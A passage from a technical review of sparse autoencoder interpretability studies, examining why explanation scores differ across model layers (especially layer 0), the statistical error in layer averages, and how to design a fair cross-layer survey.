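The study also compared three types of SAE and found that SAE type accounted for no more than about 15% of the variance in any score, less than the four other choices combined. This is a reason not to compare depth trends from studies that used different texts or samples, but it does not show that any published trend is false. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only one layer of each model, which they list as a limitation, so their results do not show whether the noise changes with depth or whether a full curve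 would keep its shape when repeated.

The choice of text also affects which latents a survey includes. Of the sampled Pythia latents, 258 were active at least once in the Pile but only 215 in Wikipedia. Requiring ten activating passages would have removed about half of the Apertus latents. If rare latents are more common in some layers, such a rule will remove more latents from those layers, and perhaps the ones that are hardest to explain.

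### The error in a layer's average

Even with a perfect scorer, a layer's average depends on which units the researchers happen to sample. The spread of Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14 if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. For 100 units, the standard error of the average is

0.14 / √100 = 0.014

The difference between two such layer averages has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of less than 0.04 could easily be chance. If the scores in *From Input to Output* had the same spread, its averages over 50 latents per layer would each have a standard error of about 0.02.

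When a trend is steady, fitting a straight line through all the layer averages uses more of the data than comparing layers two at a time. With 100 units in each of 42 layers, the fitted change from the first layer to the last has a standard error of about 0.007, so a steady drift of 0.02 would be detectable. But this calculation assumes that sampling units is the only source of error. If the dictionary at one layer is unusually good or bad, scoring more of its latents will not correct the average.

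### The conflict over layer 0

Layer 0 latents scored worst in Paulo and colleagues' survey of Gemma 2 9B but had the best input scores in the DAFI study of Gemma 2 2B. The two studies used dictionaries from the same suite but differed in many other ways.

| | Paulo and colleagues | DAFI, input score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Dictionary | 131,072 latents | About 16,000 latents |
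| Latents per layer | About 300 | 50 |
| Explanation | One attempt | First draft, then up to ten rounds |
| Activating text | Real passages that activate the latent | Prompts written to fit the explanation |
| Other text | Random passages | Prompts on closely related subjects |
| Layer 0 | Lowest | Highest |

The repeated attempts in DAFI do not explain the conflict, because layer 0 already had the highest input score in the first drafts.

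In Gemma 2 9B as a whole, Paulo and colleagues found lower scores with the narrow dictionaries than with the wide ones. Narrowness therefore does not generally make latents easier to explain, which makes dictionary width a less likely cause, although layer 0 could be an exception. They have published explanations for both widths, so researchers could check layer 0 without training anything new.

The source of the text also had little effect on the overall results. Paulo and colleagues' median detection score rose only from 0.74 to 0.76 when they switched from their usual web text to the Pile. Again, this comparison does not separate layer 0 from the other layers. Neither study ran its method on both models, so the effect of model size is untested.

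The most plausible reason is the difference between the tests. An explanation that names one of many triggers can do well in DAFI's test and badly in Paulo and colleagues'. The separate parts of DAFI's input score suggest a second reason. In the first drafts, 92% of the prompts that fitted a layer 0 description activated the latent, compared with 84–86% at the other layers. The gap was larger for related prompts meant to leave the latent inactive, which did so 94% of the time at layer 0 and 74–80% of the time elsewhere.

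A latent that responds to one word passes the related-prompt part of DAFI's test almost automatically. A layer 0 latent for "progress" will normally stay silent on "advancement", even though the words are close in meaning. A later latent for the concept of progress might fire on both, so the test is harder for latents that respond to meanings. This follows from how the test works, but nobody has measured how much of layer 0's lead it explains.

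Another possibility is that weak activations in early layers follow different patterns from strong ones. Gao and colleagues noticed that a latent's activation strengths often form several clusters, especially in early layers. If the clusters correspond to different triggers, Paulo and colleagues' explainer would have had to cover them all, because it was given activations from the whole range. This could have produced broad explanations like those of the two layer 0 noun latents in their published examples. This is a conjecture, because Gao and colleagues' observation was informal and came from other models.

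A direct test would swap the scoring methods. Researchers could run DAFI's prompts on Paulo and colleagues' explanations of layer 0 and a few later layers, and score DAFI's explanations on real passages from the whole activation range. If layer 0's rank depended on the scoring method for both sets of explanations, the scoring method would be the cause. If it depended on which set was scored, the cause would be the explainer or the examples it was given. Doing this for both models would separate out the effect of model size.

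### A fair comparison across layers

For a fair survey, researchers would start with one model and train the same type of dictionary at every layer, with the same width and number of active latents. They should train each dictionary until it stops improving, because a fixed amount of text could leave the early ones undertrained. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries for earlier layers needed noticeably more text before they stopped improving. Researchers should also train several dictionaries per layer from different random starts, to measure how much of the difference between layers comes from the dictionaries.

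Dictionaries with these settings matched would still differ in quality. With width and sparsity fixed, reconstruction error in GPT-2 Small's residual stream rose with depth until the last two layers, so the survey should report reconstruction error next to the scores. Also scoring neurons, and latents trained on each MLP block's output, would help separate what a layer adds from what the residual stream carries forward.

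Researchers should compare units that fire at similar rates across layers. They could sort units into bands, such as 0.01–0.1% and 0.1–1% of tokens, and plot score against depth separately for each band. They should also report how many units in each layer fired too rarely to score. Otherwise, a change in which units were scored could look like a change in how easy units are to explain.

Comparing layers requires using the same text, explainer, scorer and sampling rule for each. For each unit, the explainer could write one explanation from the passages that activate it most and another from passages across its whole activation range. Both explanations should be tested on activating passages from the whole range. The non-activating test passages should include random text, text with the same tokens in different contexts, and text that activates similar units. Some passages should be much longer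 than 32 tokens. Reporting recall and precision separately would show whether explanations at a given depth are too narrow or too broad.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting the ICC, along with how often the same units score highest. A survey of depth also needs to recompute the whole depth curve for each draw. A dip at layer 0 that appears with every draw and in two or more kinds of score would be much stronger evidence than one that appears once. The survey also needs to score a randomly initialised copy of the model in the same way, since scores in small Pythia models fall with depth even without training.

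The number of units needed depends on the size of the effect. The survey would need about 770 units per layer for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 between two layers, assuming the same spread of 0.14. Running detection and fuzzing with 100 passages per test on 800 latents in each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers would cost about $425 at the prices Paulo and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 70B. Five draws would cost a little over $2,000, excluding dictionary training.
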